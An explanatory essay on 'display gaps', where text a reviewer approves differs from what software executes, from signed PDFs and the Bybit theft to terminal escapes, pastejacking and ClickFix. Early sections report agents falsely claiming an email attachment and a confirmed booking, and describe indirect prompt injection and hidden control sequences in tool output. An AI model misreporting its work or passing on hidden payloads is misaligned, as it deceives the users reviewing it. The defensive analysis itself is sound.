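# When the reviewed view differs from the underlying text: display gaps in the review of untrusted model output

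## How the same text becomes a view and an action

A display gap occurs when the text on a reviewer's screen does not determine what a computer will do with it. The problem arises wherever a person checks something before a machine acts on it, such as a contract before a digital signature, a command before it runs, or a code change before the program is built. It now also arises with language models, which write commands, code and messages that people review before other software acts on them.

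The underlying bytes are the exact data that a computer stores or sends. Software decodes, parses and lays out those bytes to produce the rendered view, which is what the reviewer sees on screen and judges. The consumer, which works from the underlying bytes rather than the rendered view, is whatever receives the text after the review: a clipboard, a shell (the program that runs typed commands), a compiler, a parser or some other tool.

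### Why model output counts as untrusted

A model can be wrong without anyone attacking it. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, an entry in the Open Worldwide Application Security Project's (OWASP) list of risks for language-model software, warns that a model may invent the name of a software package, and that a developer who trusts the name may download malware. Models can also misreport their own work. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) examined agents, which are models that act through tools such as a browser or a mail program. One agent wrote in an email that it had attached a handbook, but its call to the mail tool included no attachment. Another, assigned to book flights, claimed to see a reservation page without having taken the snapshot that would have shown it. It then put two events in a real Google Calendar with the status "confirmed" and told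 the user that the booking was complete, although nothing in the run had verified it.

Outsiders can also shape what a model writes, because much of what it reads comes from web pages, emails and shared documents written by strangers. In an indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in such material and the model follows them. OWASP gives the example of a website summariser that reads a page with planted instructions, gathers private content from the user's conversation and sends it to the attacker's server. A model may also copy a stranger's text into its answer exactly, including any invisible characters. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Insecure output handling* warns that software that treats such output as safe may give users indirect access to functions they should not control.

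It is still hard to say how common the problem is. In August 2026, practitioners ranked prompt injection first on OWASP's list for the third year running, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that relatively few cases have been recorded. Improper output handling, meaning a failure to check what a model writes before other software uses it, fell from fifth place in the 2025 list to tenth and last, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. OWASP (2026) describes the new ranking as expert judgment tested against thousands of incidents. The list ranks broad risks and does not count how many reviewers were misled by what they saw on a screen.

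The standard advice is to treat the model like any other user. OWASP tells developers to validate a model's responses before passing them to other systems, and to keep model text separate from the fixed part of a database query. These checks work when developers can specify acceptable input in advance, but they cannot determine whether a harmless-looking command is the one the user wanted. *AllPath* (2026), an account of a deployed trading agent, leaves such judgments to the human alone and requires the system to give that person a real chance to check.

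### One answer, two paths

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant how to read a file of notes, and the assistant answers, "To see your notes, run `cat notes.txt`." The command `cat` prints the contents of a file.

The answer reaches the user's computer as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, and the chat program decodes them into characters. Nearly all current software does this with Unicode, a standard that gives every character a number called its code point. Code points are usually written as "U+" followed by a hexadecimal number, so U+0061 is the small Latin letter a. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure* chapter gives the number of available code points as 1,114,112. UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web, stores each code point in one to four bytes. Unaccented Latin letters, digits, spaces and common punctuation take one byte each, so the thirteen characters of `cat notes.txt`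 take thirteen bytes.

Chat assistants commonly write in Markdown, a plain-text format in which asterisks mark emphasis and backticks mark code. The chat program next parses the Markdown and converts it into HTML, the markup language of web pages, where tags such as `<p>` and `<code>` mark paragraphs and code. Some sites then change the HTML further. GitHub, where programmers share and review code, removes what it considers unsafe. The browser applies CSS, a style language that sets fonts, colours, sizes and positions and can also hide part of a page.

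Finally, the browser picks a glyph (a drawn shape) for each character or group of characters. Unicode defines the characters, and font makers design their shapes. The Unicode Consortium requires software to make text legible, but does not expect two programs to display the same text identically.

The path to execution is shorter. The user copies the command to the clipboard and pastes it into a terminal, the text window where a shell takes commands. The shell splits the line at the space, finds the program `cat` and passes it the string `notes.txt`. `cat` then opens the file with exactly that name. Fonts and style sheets don't affect any of these steps. However, a web page can place different text on the clipboard from the text the user selected, which is called pastejacking. An agent doesn't need the clipboard. The model produces a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and its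 inputs, and the surrounding software passes the command to the shell. This often happens after the kind of approval prompt that *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes, where the agent pauses until a person agrees.

The two paths also give different meanings to the same characters. In HTML, `<` opens a tag, so a program must write `&lt;` to display the character itself. Replacing a character with a code like this is called escaping. Shells and databases each have their own special characters, so text that is safe to display may still be unsafe to run. OWASP therefore advises developers to choose the encoding according to where the text will end up.

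### When the view does not determine the action

Let b be a string of bytes, V(b) the view that the reviewer gets of it, and C(b) what the consumer does with it. A display gap exists when there are two strings b and b′ such that

V(b) = V(b′) but C(b) ≠ C(b′).

The name of the notes file can produce a display gap. The o in "notes" is a Latin letter, but the Unicode Consortium acknowledges that most fonts show little or no difference between it, the Cyrillic o and the Greek omicron. The Unicode standard encodes the three letters separately because they belong to different scripts and because many older encodings already distinguished them.

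| | b | b′ |
|---|---|---|
| Letter after the n | Latin o, U+006F | Cyrillic o, U+043E |
| UTF-8 bytes of "notes" | 6E 6F 74 65 73 | 6E D0 BE 74 65 73 |
| Length of the whole command | 13 bytes | 14 bytes |
| On the screen | cat notes.txt | cat notes.txt |
| In a folder that holds only the Latin-named file | prints the notes | reports that there is no such file |

The worst outcome here is an error message, but if the folder held a file under each name, the second command would print the wrong file without an error.

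Let V(b) be what the reader sees when text b is displayed, and C(b) the action the consumer takes on it. If no two texts look the same but lead to different actions, each view goes with exactly one action, and C(b) = f(V(b)) for some function f. A reader who knew the consumer well enough could then work out the action from the screen alone. If two such texts do exist, even a careful reader who is shown one of them can't tell from the screen which action will follow.

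A designer can remove such a pair by changing V so that different bytes always look different, which makes it an injective view. The Cyrillic letter might then appear as the visible code `U+043E`. The designer can instead narrow what the consumer accepts, for instance by refusing file names that mix alphabets. The definition doesn't strictly require an injective view, since two strings can safely look alike if the consumer treats them alike. For example, *CommonMark Spec* (MacFarlane, 2024), an attempt to define Markdown without ambiguity, gives a tab the same effect as four spaces when it indents a further paragraph of a list item, so confusing the two there is harmless for a Markdown converter. The difference does matter for `make`, a common tool for building software, which by default requires a tab at the start of each command line in its instruction file and stops with an error if it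 finds spaces.

V also changes with the font, window width and software version, and C changes with the system that runs the command. A test on one screen can reveal a gap, but finding none there doesn't rule out a gap on another screen.

### Five kinds of cause

- Text omitted from the view: the bytes hold something that the screen does not show.
- Text reordered: the screen shows characters in a different order from the one in storage.
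- Lookalike characters: different code points have the same or nearly the same shape.
- Different parsing: the program that draws the view and the consumer derive different meanings from the same bytes, which is a parser differential.
- Replacement after review: the consumer receives different bytes from those the reviewer saw.

Omission often involves characters that have no shape. Control characters, in the broad sense, include Unicode's format characters, which are invisible but affect their neighbours, and its 65 control codes, most of which take their meaning from other standards. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, notes that sequences containing control codes can move the cursor or clear the screen in a terminal. A view can also omit something that nobody meant to hide. *AllPath* describes a deployment in which four trading strategies stayed in draft for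 days. Their stop-losses, orders meant to sell a holding once its price falls to a set level, were never active, yet every page displayed the strategies as normal. Drafts and active strategies looked the same but behaved differently, so this was a display gap with no attacker. The developers later added a badge.

Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, and Unicode text is stored in roughly the order people type it, so software has to reorder text that mixes directions for display. The Unicode Consortium publishes an algorithm for this and defines invisible characters that set the direction where the letters alone leave it unclear. Trojan Source, a technique from 2021, uses those characters to make program code look different from what the compiler receives, but deleting them everywhere would damage legitimate text.

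Some lookalikes are the same character written with different code points. The letter Ü can be the single code point U+00DC, or a plain U followed by a combining mark for the two dots. Unicode treats the two as equivalent and defines normalisation, a procedure that converts both to the same form. But normalisation does not help with the file of notes, because a Latin o and a Cyrillic o are different letters.

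Markdown is an everyday example of text that different programs can parse differently. MacFarlane lists fourteen questions that Gruber's original description left open. One is which definition applies when a document defines the same link twice, first as `/url1` and then as `/url2`. If the previewer uses the first definition and the publishing program uses the last, the reviewer checks `/url1` but the published link goes to `/url2`. Markdown has no syntax errors, so neither program reports an error, and the difference may go unnoticed for some time.

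A parser can also discard a distinction before the text is displayed. In ordinary prose, `f&ouml;o` and `föo` both appear as "föo", and a program that follows MacFarlane need not record which one the author typed. Inside a code span, the program shows the six characters of `&ouml;` literally. Displaying commands as code therefore prevents this confusion, but a Cyrillic o still looks like a Latin one.

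Replacing a file after review fits the formula only if b includes the file's history up to execution. The reviewer sees the same view whether the file stays the same after approval or someone edits it a minute later, but the consumer does different things in the two cases. *AllPath* deals with part of this problem. Its system computes the diff, the list of changed lines, from the current file each time it draws the page instead of storing it when the agent proposes a revision, and it warns the reviewer if the file has changed since the proposal. This catches changes made between proposal and display, but changes made between display and execution call for binding, which makes an approval valid only for the exact action the reviewer saw.

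Reviewers also miss things that are in full view. Suppose the user wants a copy of the notes in the folder `new`, the assistant writes `cp notes.txt old/`, and the user approves it in a hurry. The two folder names look different, so there is no display gap. The user needed more time or a clearer explanation, not a more exact rendering. Long output makes display gaps harder to distinguish from oversights. A command on line 400 of a scrolling box is available to the reviewer, even if few people will scroll that far. But if the box stops at line 300 without indicating that more text follows, the command is missing from the view, and even a careful reviewer can't see it.

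## Signed documents and payments, 1998 to 2025

People first studied display gaps in digital signatures, long before they had language model output to review. To sign a file, a program computes a digest, a short cryptographic fingerprint of the file's exact bytes, and combines it with a private key that only the signer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's owner signed those bytes and that nobody has changed them since. But the signature covers only the bytes, not the contract as the signer saw it on screen.

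The phrase "what you see is what you sign" dates from 1998. Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?* credits it to the security company's founder, Peter Landrock, and its chief technology officer, Torben Pedersen, who wanted signatures that would be legally valid across Europe. The concern had already come up in December 1996, in a mailing-list exchange about fonts that a document downloads when it opens. Briscoe (1996) proposed that a signature should cover every resource the document refers to, and every resource those refer to in turn. Peter Lipp of Graz University of Technology replied that the signing program could choose which resources to include, but Briscoe doubted that any programmer could foresee all the ways of linking to a resource.

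Nobody can literally meet the requirement that what you see is what you sign (WYSIWYS). As Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues point out in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, a signer never sees the bits of a document, only one of their possible representations. A more workable aim is for the signer and everyone who later relies on the signature to see equivalent documents.

Suppose Alice signs an expense form to approve it, and Bob pays it. One file always shows 2,000, while another shows 2,000 to Alice and 20,000 to Bob. Alice sees the same form in both files and her signature is valid on either, but Bob pays different sums. This is a display gap in which the consumer is a second person with a document viewer.

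### How a document changes under a valid signature

Kain, Smith and Asokan (2002), in *Digital Signatures and Electronic Documents*, examined this problem because Dartmouth College was planning to use signatures for payroll forms and homework. They found that a view often depends on what they called hidden parameters, such as the date, the reader's computer, the reader's mouse movements or a file elsewhere on the network. If e stands for all of these, the view is V(b, e). The signature fixes b and leaves e free. Active content, meaning instructions inside a document that run when someone opens it, can exploit this as follows:

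1. The author of an expense form adds a field that shows 2,000 until the 15th of the month and 20,000 from the 16th.
2. Alice opens the form on the 10th, sees 2,000 and signs. Her signature covers the whole rule, because the rule is part of the bytes.
3. Bob opens the form on the 20th. The bytes are the same, so the signature passes the check.
4. Bob's program applies the rule again and shows 20,000.

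The author has to choose both sums before Alice signs. This limit doesn't apply if the document loads text or a picture from a web server, because the signature covers the address and not what the server sends. Kain and colleagues imagined a student who submits such a document before the deadline, receives a signed timestamp, and keeps writing until the instructor marks it. If the instructor posts sample solutions in the meantime, the student can copy them.

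Even when a document contains no instructions, two computers with different fonts can show different text for the same stored characters. Alsaid and Mitchell, in *Dynamic content attacks on digital signatures*, cite work by Jøsang and colleagues from 2002 in which font substitution gave one document different meanings on different computers. FSFLA (2024), the Latin American sister organisation of the Free Software Foundation, describes a PDF font that most viewers displayed normally but some printers shrank to a thousandth of the intended size. Someone who printed a contract, read the paper copy and then signed the file could miss a clause that was legible on screen.

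Kain and colleagues tried their examples on real signing products. General-purpose tools that signed any file accepted the changeable Word, Excel and PDF documents, and Microsoft Outlook's built-in signatures accepted changeable HTML mail. A product that added its own signing buttons to Microsoft Office was also vulnerable, partly because it checked the signature when the document opened, before the content changed. Other products were more resistant. Silanis ApproveIt blocked the date fields but not macros (small programs inside a document), and Acrobat's invisible signatures made changes easy to notice. Kain and colleagues did not claim to have found every route, but their exploratory survey was enough to stop the university's deployment.

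### What the PDF tests found in 2021

By 2021 the PDF viewers had dealt with the simplest cases. *Shadow Attacks* (Mainka, Mladenov and Rohlmann, 2021) reports that all of them warned about scripts and outside content that changed a signed file, and examines instead a feature that signed contracts need. A PDF program saves a change by appending it to the end of the file without altering the earlier bytes, so a second party can add a signature without invalidating the first. Because the first signature covers only a fixed range of those earlier bytes, its cryptographic check still passes after an addition, and the viewer has to judge whether the addition is harmless.

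In *Shadow Attacks*, the attacker drafts the document, as an employee or project partner often does, and hides a second version of some content in it. The signer sees only the harmless version. After the signing, the attacker appends a small change that displays the hidden one. Many PDF viewers accepted such changes because each looked routine, such as a new font definition or a new order for the same form fields. If the change redefines a font, the file still stores the account number that the signer approved, but the screen shows different digits. Copying the number into another program would expose the change, because the copy contains the stored digits.

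The team tested 29 viewers, counting versions for Windows, macOS and Linux separately. Sixteen, including Adobe's, were vulnerable to at least one form of the attack. Another ten showed the same warning for a legitimate second signature as for altered content, so a user could not tell them apart. The other three had no reported weakness.

When the researchers tested again in December 2020, seven months after reporting the flaws, vendors had fixed 15 of the 26 affected applications. Adobe and the maker of PDF Architect said that their software now compares the document with and without the appended part. PDF Architect also treats a signature as invalid if an addition replaces an existing font. Foxit checks whether the document's permissions allow each addition. LibreOffice, which previously flagged only changes inside the signed range, now notifies users when a signature covers just part of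 the file.

A related test covered certified PDFs, whose first signer can forbid all later changes, allow others to fill in forms and add signatures, or allow comments as well. Rohlmann, Mladenov and colleagues (2021), in *Breaking the Specification*, found that permitted comments could cover the certified text in 15 of 26 viewers, and permitted signatures could do so in eight. Only two viewers withstood every variant, including those that exploited bugs in particular programs. The bar at the top of the page showed a valid certification, while the added comments were often listed in a separate panel that the reader had to open. Adobe, Foxit and LibreOffice issued patches in late 2020 or early 2021, and the researchers reported the remaining problem to the bodies that write the PDF standard.

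Both sets of counts describe software of that period, but the underlying problem is more lasting. A format that allows changes after signing needs a rule for which changes are harmless, and a mistake in that rule reopens the gap. Checking a file before signing it helps only partly. Mainka and colleagues wrote a tool that looks for hidden content in unsigned files, but it can't usefully flag a font prepared for later replacement, since ordinary documents also contain several fonts.

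### Static pictures and trusted displays

One way to close the gap is to make the view depend only on the signed bytes. Austria took this approach in its signature rules, which Kain and colleagues describe as allowing only formats with an available specification and without "dynamic changes" or "invisibilities". Plain text comes close to meeting this standard, but few businesses would give up formatted documents. Kain and colleagues also doubted that they could certify any rich format as free of changing content.

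Signing an image of the document is more practical. In a commercial product that Alsaid and Mitchell describe, the signing program acts as a printer. The word processor prints the document to it, and the program stores the result as an image, shows it to the user and signs it. Scripts and linked files can't change the image afterwards, and the signing program doesn't need to support the original format. The drawback is that the signed file is larger and can't be edited or used for calculations. Alsaid and Mitchell suggest having the original application produce a static version of the document for signing and again for verification, but an attacker could change the file's extension so that the wrong application opens it. They therefore recommend signing the file name too.

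A picture is of little use if an attacker controls the computer that shows it, because the machine can display one image and sign another. Josang and Alfayyadh (2008), in *Robust WYSIWYS*, argue that users can hardly ever establish the integrity of a general-purpose computer, which makes signing on one untrustworthy in principle. Their method applies directly only to text in ASCII, the basic set of unaccented letters, digits and punctuation. Anything more elaborate would need a specially defined layout language.

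A smart card stops the computer from copying the private key stored on it, but a card without a screen can't show its owner what it is about to sign. *Providing authentication to messages signed with a smart card in hostile environments* (Stabell-Kulø, Arild and Myrvang, 1999) works around this with a separate verification server, a substitution table and a one-time pad (a secret key used only once).

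Banking devices and hardware wallets (small devices that hold cryptocurrency keys) have their own screens. In *What You Approve Is What Executes*, which adapts the idea to AI agents, Weng (2026) describes this as a trusted display with a direct data path. The transaction goes from a protected chip to the device's screen without passing through the computer's software. Malware on the computer can still submit the wrong payment, but it can't make the device show one payment and sign another.

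That guarantee holds only if the chip decodes the transaction, the screen shows everything that matters, and the owner reads that small screen instead of trusting the larger, more convenient one beside it.

### Codes tied to the amount and payee

European technical standards from 2018 require dynamic linking for remote payments, according to *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026). The payer must see the amount and the payee during authentication, the code that approves the payment must be linked to both, and changing either must invalidate the code.

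In a simple design, the payer's device and the bank share a secret key k, and the device computes

code = F(k, amount, payee, n),

where F is a cryptographic function and n is a number used only once. The bank repeats the calculation with the payment it is about to make. If a customer approves 50 euros to a garden shop and malware changes the payee on the way, the bank gets a different result and refuses. An ordinary one-time code gives no such protection, because malware can attach it to any payment.

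Dynamic linking is an early form of binding, and it is only as reliable as the display used with it. If malware controls the screen, it can show the garden shop while requesting a code for a different account, and the bank will accept that code. Kodathala and colleagues note the same weakness in passkeys, which are signing keys held on a user's device. The passkey signs the request but doesn't display it, so the user sees whatever the web page shows.

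The rule also covers only the amount and the payee. If a fraudster persuades a customer to pay a false invoice, the customer sees the true amount and payee, and the code is valid. Those two facts describe most of what an ordinary bank transfer does, but other transactions can have consequences that neither fact reveals.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI, which gave that figure, attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the funds in a wallet run by a smart contract (a program on the Ethereum blockchain) that moved money only when several people had signed. The signers prepared and reviewed transactions through a web interface from the company Safe. Attackers had compromised a Safe developer's computer and used that access to alter the interface.

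Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, wrote afterwards that the signers had seen the correct address on a page at Safe's URL. But the message they signed replaced the logic of the wallet's contract, which gave the attackers control of the wallet, and they emptied it. The signers' hardware wallets did not translate the contract call into terms a person could judge, so the signers were doing what cryptocurrency users call blind signing.

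The cryptography worked as designed, since the contract carried out exactly the message the signers had approved. Requiring several signatures added little protection because all the signers relied on the same false page. A trusted screen could have exposed the mismatch only by showing the call in readable form. Weng assumes that a person can understand the bytes of a wallet transaction after light decoding, which is reasonable for a simple transfer but too optimistic for a call that rewrites a contract.

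Later work has concentrated on showing signers readable descriptions of transactions. The Ethereum Foundation named blind signing among the network's main security problems in 2025. A proposed standard called ERC-7730, which the wallet maker Ledger had begun before the theft, lets developers publish a file that specifies how wallets should label each part of a contract call. A device could then show a label such as "Replace wallet contract" instead of a string of digits, which would have given people expecting a routine transfer a good reason to stop. Signing then also depends on the file being accurate, because a wrong label would mislead the signer even if the device worked correctly.

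Even with readable labels, the signer must still make the decision and may not know what a new contract can do once it replaces the old one. Weng therefore claims only that a trusted display shows faithfully what is being signed, and leaves the question of whether signers understand it to studies with human subjects.

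## Terminals and the clipboard, 2003 to 2026

Programmers and administrators read files, logs and program output in a terminal, which treats some bytes as instructions for the display. When they copy a command from a web page into a terminal, they usually don't see the clipboard's contents before pasting. In both cases, the text a person approves can differ from the text they run.

### How a terminal draws text

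Terminal programs imitate physical devices that Digital Equipment Corporation once made, such as the VT100, a history David Leadbeater traces in a write-up on dgl.cx. Programs running in a terminal control the screen by including escape sequences in their output. An escape sequence is the escape character, byte 1B, followed by ordinary characters that specify an operation. In an example from G-Research's *The terminal escapes*, the escape character followed by `[31m` turns the text after it red. Other sequences move the cursor, erase part of the screen or change the window's title.

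Even a backspace can make the displayed text differ from the file, because a terminal moves the cursor back and lets the next characters overwrite the earlier ones. If `note.txt` contains the word "old", three backspaces and the word "new", printing it to a terminal leaves only "new" visible.

| Command | On the screen |
|---|---|
| `cat note.txt` | new |
| `cat -v note.txt` | old^H^H^Hnew |

With plain `cat`, this file looks the same as one containing only "new", but a search for "old" would find a match. Leadbeater shows that the same trick works on a shell script, so that the shell runs a different command from the one displayed.

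The second row uses caret notation, which replaces each control character with a caret and the visible character whose code is 64 higher. Backspace has code 8 and H has code 72, so a backspace appears as `^H`. Escape has code 27 and appears as `^[`. The terminal receives only printable characters, so it displays them instead of carrying out a command. The GNU version of `cat -v` also writes every byte outside ASCII as a code. The Cyrillic o from the notes file appears as `M-PM->`, which exposes the lookalike but makes ordinary Russian text unreadable. The notation is also ambiguous, since a file that contains a literal caret followed by an H looks the same as one with a backspace.

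The viewer `less`, which `git diff` uses by default to show code changes, processes backspaces instead of escaping them, so it can hide text in the same way. Its `-U` option makes control characters visible, but Leadbeater notes that it also marks tabs, which makes most source code awkward to read.

### Who should filter the output

Digital Defense's *Terminal Emulator Security Issues* (2003), by H D Moore, collected these problems. Moore did not claim to have discovered anything new. People had been attacking terminals with hostile input for more than ten years, and everything he described was a documented feature. He explained how a stranger's text could reach an administrator's screen. The Apache web server, for example, tried to clean its access logs but let escape characters into its error logs, so anyone who sent it a suitable request could affect the terminal of whoever read the error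 log.

Some terminals of the time also had escape sequences that wrote files or put text on the user's command line. Writing a file needed no action from the user, because the terminal acted on the bytes as it displayed them. Text on the command line ran only if the user pressed Enter, so an attacker had to hide the text and give the user a reason to press the key.

Moore thought the ideal solution was to clean all data before displaying it. But no one could guarantee that every command-line tool would do so, so he put the responsibility on the terminal, which should turn off any feature that reaches files or the command line unless the user asks for it. The next day, Jennings (2003) replied for the terminal program Eterm in *Re: Terminal Emulator Security Issues*. He first considered a patch to remove control characters from window titles.

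Most terminals turned off the feature that reports the window title, but newer programs brought it back. Leadbeater's audit of terminal programs in late 2022 and 2023 led to ten entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Moore's 2003 example worked unchanged in WezTerm, a modern terminal, until its developer disabled title reporting.

### Control sequences in tool output

Many coding agents run in a terminal and print text from outside tools, which they often reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (Trail of Bits, 2025) reports that version 0.2.76 of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did not filter control sequences from tool descriptions and results, so a user could miss text that the model read. *GHSA-4HMJ-39M8-JWC7* (CVE Reports, 2026) describes a similar lack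 of filtering in the command-line client of the agent OpenClaw, which could affect what a permission prompt showed.

In these cases, the model receives the tool's text without a terminal in between, so colour and cursor instructions hide nothing from it. Bright Security's *AESI* documents a scanner test for situations where the operator sees harmless output but the model receives something else.

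Trail of Bits recommends that agents replace every 1B byte in tool output with a placeholder before printing it, on the grounds that all the sequences modern terminals recognise begin with that byte. Leadbeater's audit suggests that this is not quite true, because a few terminals, including Kitty and WezTerm, also accept a second set of control codes by default, and UTF-8 stores those without a 1B byte. Backspaces don't contain that byte either. Leadbeater considers escaping the 1B character alone a good compromise against attacks on the terminal itself, but says it does not stop text from misleading the reader. It is safer to print only printable characters and line breaks.

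Moore's reason for making the terminal responsible is weaker for agent programs. The terminal receives tool output and the agent's formatting in one stream, but the agent can distinguish them, so it can clean the tool's text before adding its own colours. Trail of Bits also offers a wrapper, mcp-context-protector, which filters control characters from tool connections.

### How copied text can differ from the page

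A browser copies everything in the selection, including any text the reader can't see. *Prevent websites from tampering with data copied to the clipboard*, a 2013 bug report by a Firefox user named adrian, describes copying a one-line download command from a demonstration page and finding several other commands in the middle of it. The reply on Mozilla's bug tracker was that the other text was displayed too, and "you just didn't see it". Mozilla closed the report as a duplicate.

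That answer makes sense from the browser's side, because the page contained the extra words and the user's selection ran across them. Styling had only hidden them from view. In a harmless version, the page would show `cat notes.txt` but contain `cat -n notes.txt`. A user who copied and ran the line would get line numbers they hadn't asked for.

A script can change the clipboard without hiding anything on the page. The developer Dylan Ayrey demonstrated this in 2016 and called it pastejacking. According to SecurityWeek's *Pastejacking Attack Allows Hackers to Execute Malicious Code*, his page displayed `echo "not evil"`, a command that prints the words in quotation marks. A reader who copied it with the keyboard got `echo "evil"` followed by a newline, the character that ends a line. The script supplied this text regardless of which part of the page the reader had selected.

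Malwarebytes' *Clipboard poisoning attacks on the Mac* (2016) describes a test of Ayrey's page. The page's script waited for any keypress and set the clipboard shortly afterwards. It worked in Chrome and Firefox but not in Safari, while the older method with hidden text worked in all three. Turning off JavaScript stops Ayrey's method but leaves hidden text in the selection. Typing the command by hand avoids both, but Malwarebytes points out that a typing error in a shell command can do serious damage, which is one reason people copy commands.

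### Why the newline mattered

Terminals traditionally passed pasted text to the shell as if the user had typed it, so a newline in the clipboard ran the command just as pressing Return would. In the Malwarebytes test, Ayrey's command ran as soon as the tester pasted it, before the tester could read the real command on the command line.

Some terminal programs already warned about newlines in pasted text, but iTerm, a popular replacement for Apple's Terminal, checked only for a newline at the end. Malwarebytes pasted a series of commands with newlines between them and none after the last, and iTerm ran all but the last without a warning. A useful check has to look for newlines anywhere in the text.

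Bracketed paste mode deals with the cause, by letting the shell tell pasted text from typed text:

1. The shell asks the terminal to mark anything the user pastes.
2. The terminal sends a start marker, the pasted text and an end marker.
3. The shell puts everything between the markers on the command line, including any newlines, without running it.
4. The user reads the line and presses Return to run it.

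Recent versions of Bash and Zsh, two widely used shells, turn the mode on by default. It lets the user see the text that was copied to the clipboard, not just what the web page displayed. In Ayrey's example, the word "evil" would appear on the command line before anything ran.

The protection depends on both the shell and the terminal. A shell that doesn't enable the markers receives pasted text as if someone had typed it. The terminal must also remove any end marker inside the pasted text, or the shell will treat the rest as typed input. The user still has to read the line. A Cyrillic o looks like a Latin one on the command line too, and a user who expects a familiar command may press Return out of habit.

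### What a copy button copies

Chat assistants usually offer a copy button beside an answer or a block of code. Clicking it runs a script that writes a string to the clipboard, regardless of what the user has selected. The programmer decides whether that string is the model's original Markdown, the displayed text or something prepared separately.

Suppose an assistant's answer contains a link to a guide and a command.

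| Way of copying | Plain text on the clipboard |
|---|---|
| Selecting the displayed sentence | See the guide, then run cat notes.txt. |
| A button that copies the Markdown | ``See the [guide](/url1), then run `cat notes.txt`.`` |
| A button that copies only the code | `cat notes.txt` |

Copying the Markdown preserves the link's address, which the displayed sentence omits, so it is the better choice for someone who wants to check where the link goes. But it also copies the backticks around the command, and Unix shells run whatever is between backticks and substitute its output. If someone pasted the command with its backticks into a terminal, the shell would read the notes and then try to run their contents as another command.

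The clipboard can also hold several versions of the copied content. A copy button may supply plain text for a terminal and HTML for a word processor. A user who checks a command in a word processor may therefore see text that the terminal won't receive, so a plain-text editor is a better place to check.

Copy buttons can work differently in different assistants, and a software update can change how they work. A copy button for commands is easiest to trust when it copies the exact string shown in the code block and adds no newline. The block must also show the text literally, with no part hidden by styling.

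Browsers can't stop scripts from writing to the clipboard without breaking legitimate copy buttons, which rely on the same ability as Ayrey's page. They can require a click or keypress first, but a fake verification page can easily trick users into clicking.

### The rise of ClickFix

Malwarebytes knew of no real attacks using Ayrey's method in May 2016. In the past few years, criminals have made a related trick common, which security companies call ClickFix. A web page claims that something is wrong, or that visitors must prove they are human, and tells them to paste and run a command as a quick fix. Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft Defender, describes a typical case in his text/plain post *Attack Techniques*. The page silently puts the command on the clipboard when it loads, then asks the visitor to paste it somewhere Windows will run it.

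A visitor who follows such instructions may never see the command on the page, which is a display gap by omission. Other victims see the command but can't tell what it does. A more exact view wouldn't help them much, because they rely on the page's explanation.

The security company ESET reported that ClickFix attacks rose by more than 500 per cent in the first half of 2025 and made up nearly 8 per cent of all the attacks it blocked, second only to phishing. Channel Post MEA's *ESET Threat Report Warns of Rising AI-Driven Attacks, NFC Threats* reports ESET's finding that the fake verification pages ESET tracks had nearly vanished from its data in the second half of the year, after authorities and companies disrupted Lumma Stealer, a password-stealing program that such pages often delivered.

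They have since partly returned. ESET (2026) counted 108 per cent more detections between December 2025 and May 2026 than in the previous half-year, but the increase started from a low base and left the count below its early 2025 level. ESET also cautions that other detections cover later stages of the same attacks, so its count probably understates the total.

Microsoft's figures suggest a large problem but are harder to compare. Microsoft (2025) listed ClickFix first among the ways attackers had gained access to its customers' systems that year. According to FIR Risk's summary of the report, 47 per cent of notifications from Microsoft's Defender Experts service involved ClickFix. A notification doesn't necessarily mean that an attack succeeded, and the customers of a paid monitoring service aren't a representative sample of all computer users.

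Microsoft's report of October 2026 uses broader categories. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, phishing was the way in for 23 per cent of incidents, up from 7 per cent a year earlier, while social engineering (tricking people into helping an attacker) fell from 15 to 7 per cent. InfoCom's *Η AI επιταχύνει τις κυβερνοεπιθέσεις και αυξάνει την πίεση στις επιχειρήσεις* (2026) puts user execution, valid accounts, social engineering and phishing together at 73.3 per cent of attempts to gain access. ClickFix could fall under more than one of these categories, so the figures don't show whether it grew.

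The evidence is clearer that the method has spread to more groups and more systems. Recorded Future's *ClickFix Campaigns Targeting Windows and macOS* (2026) identifies five separate clusters of activity using the same basic verification story and describes the technique as a standard template.

ESET also found a variant it calls AI-fix. Attackers publish false troubleshooting pages on AI companies' content-sharing services, including Anthropic's Artifacts, OpenAI's Canvas and Microsoft's Copilot Pages. Visitors believe an assistant wrote the instructions, and the page's address belongs to a company they recognise.

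### The macOS paste prompt

Apple responded in March 2026 with macOS 26.4, which interrupts some pastes into Terminal with a dialog headed "Possible malware, Paste blocked". The user can still choose "Paste Anyway". MacRumors' *macOS 26.4 Introduces New Security Feature for Terminal Commands* (2026) quotes the warning, which lists chat agents among the places where scammers offer instructions to paste text into Terminal, along with websites, apps, files and phone calls.

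Apple's *Terminal and script protections* explains that the dialog appears only when all of these conditions hold:

- The user hasn't opened Terminal for more than 30 days.
- The Mac has no common programming tools on it.
- The text comes from one of certain apps, such as a popular web browser, Messages or Mail.

There is also a 24-hour grace period after someone sets up a new Mac. The warning does not depend on the pasted text. *macOS 26.4 Paste Protection* (2026), a collection of early reactions, includes Adam Codega's finding that even "hello world" can trigger it. He counted 74 apps on the list. The blogger Dr. Drang copied a command from Safari that downloaded and ran a script, and he got no warning when the script deleted his test folder. He uses Terminal regularly, so he was probably outside the group Apple wanted to protect.

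The prompt is therefore a reasonable safeguard for someone who has never needed a terminal until a web page tells them to open one. It does little for developers, who probably paste commands from an assistant far more often. Apple's examples of source apps also don't mention the assistants' own desktop programs.

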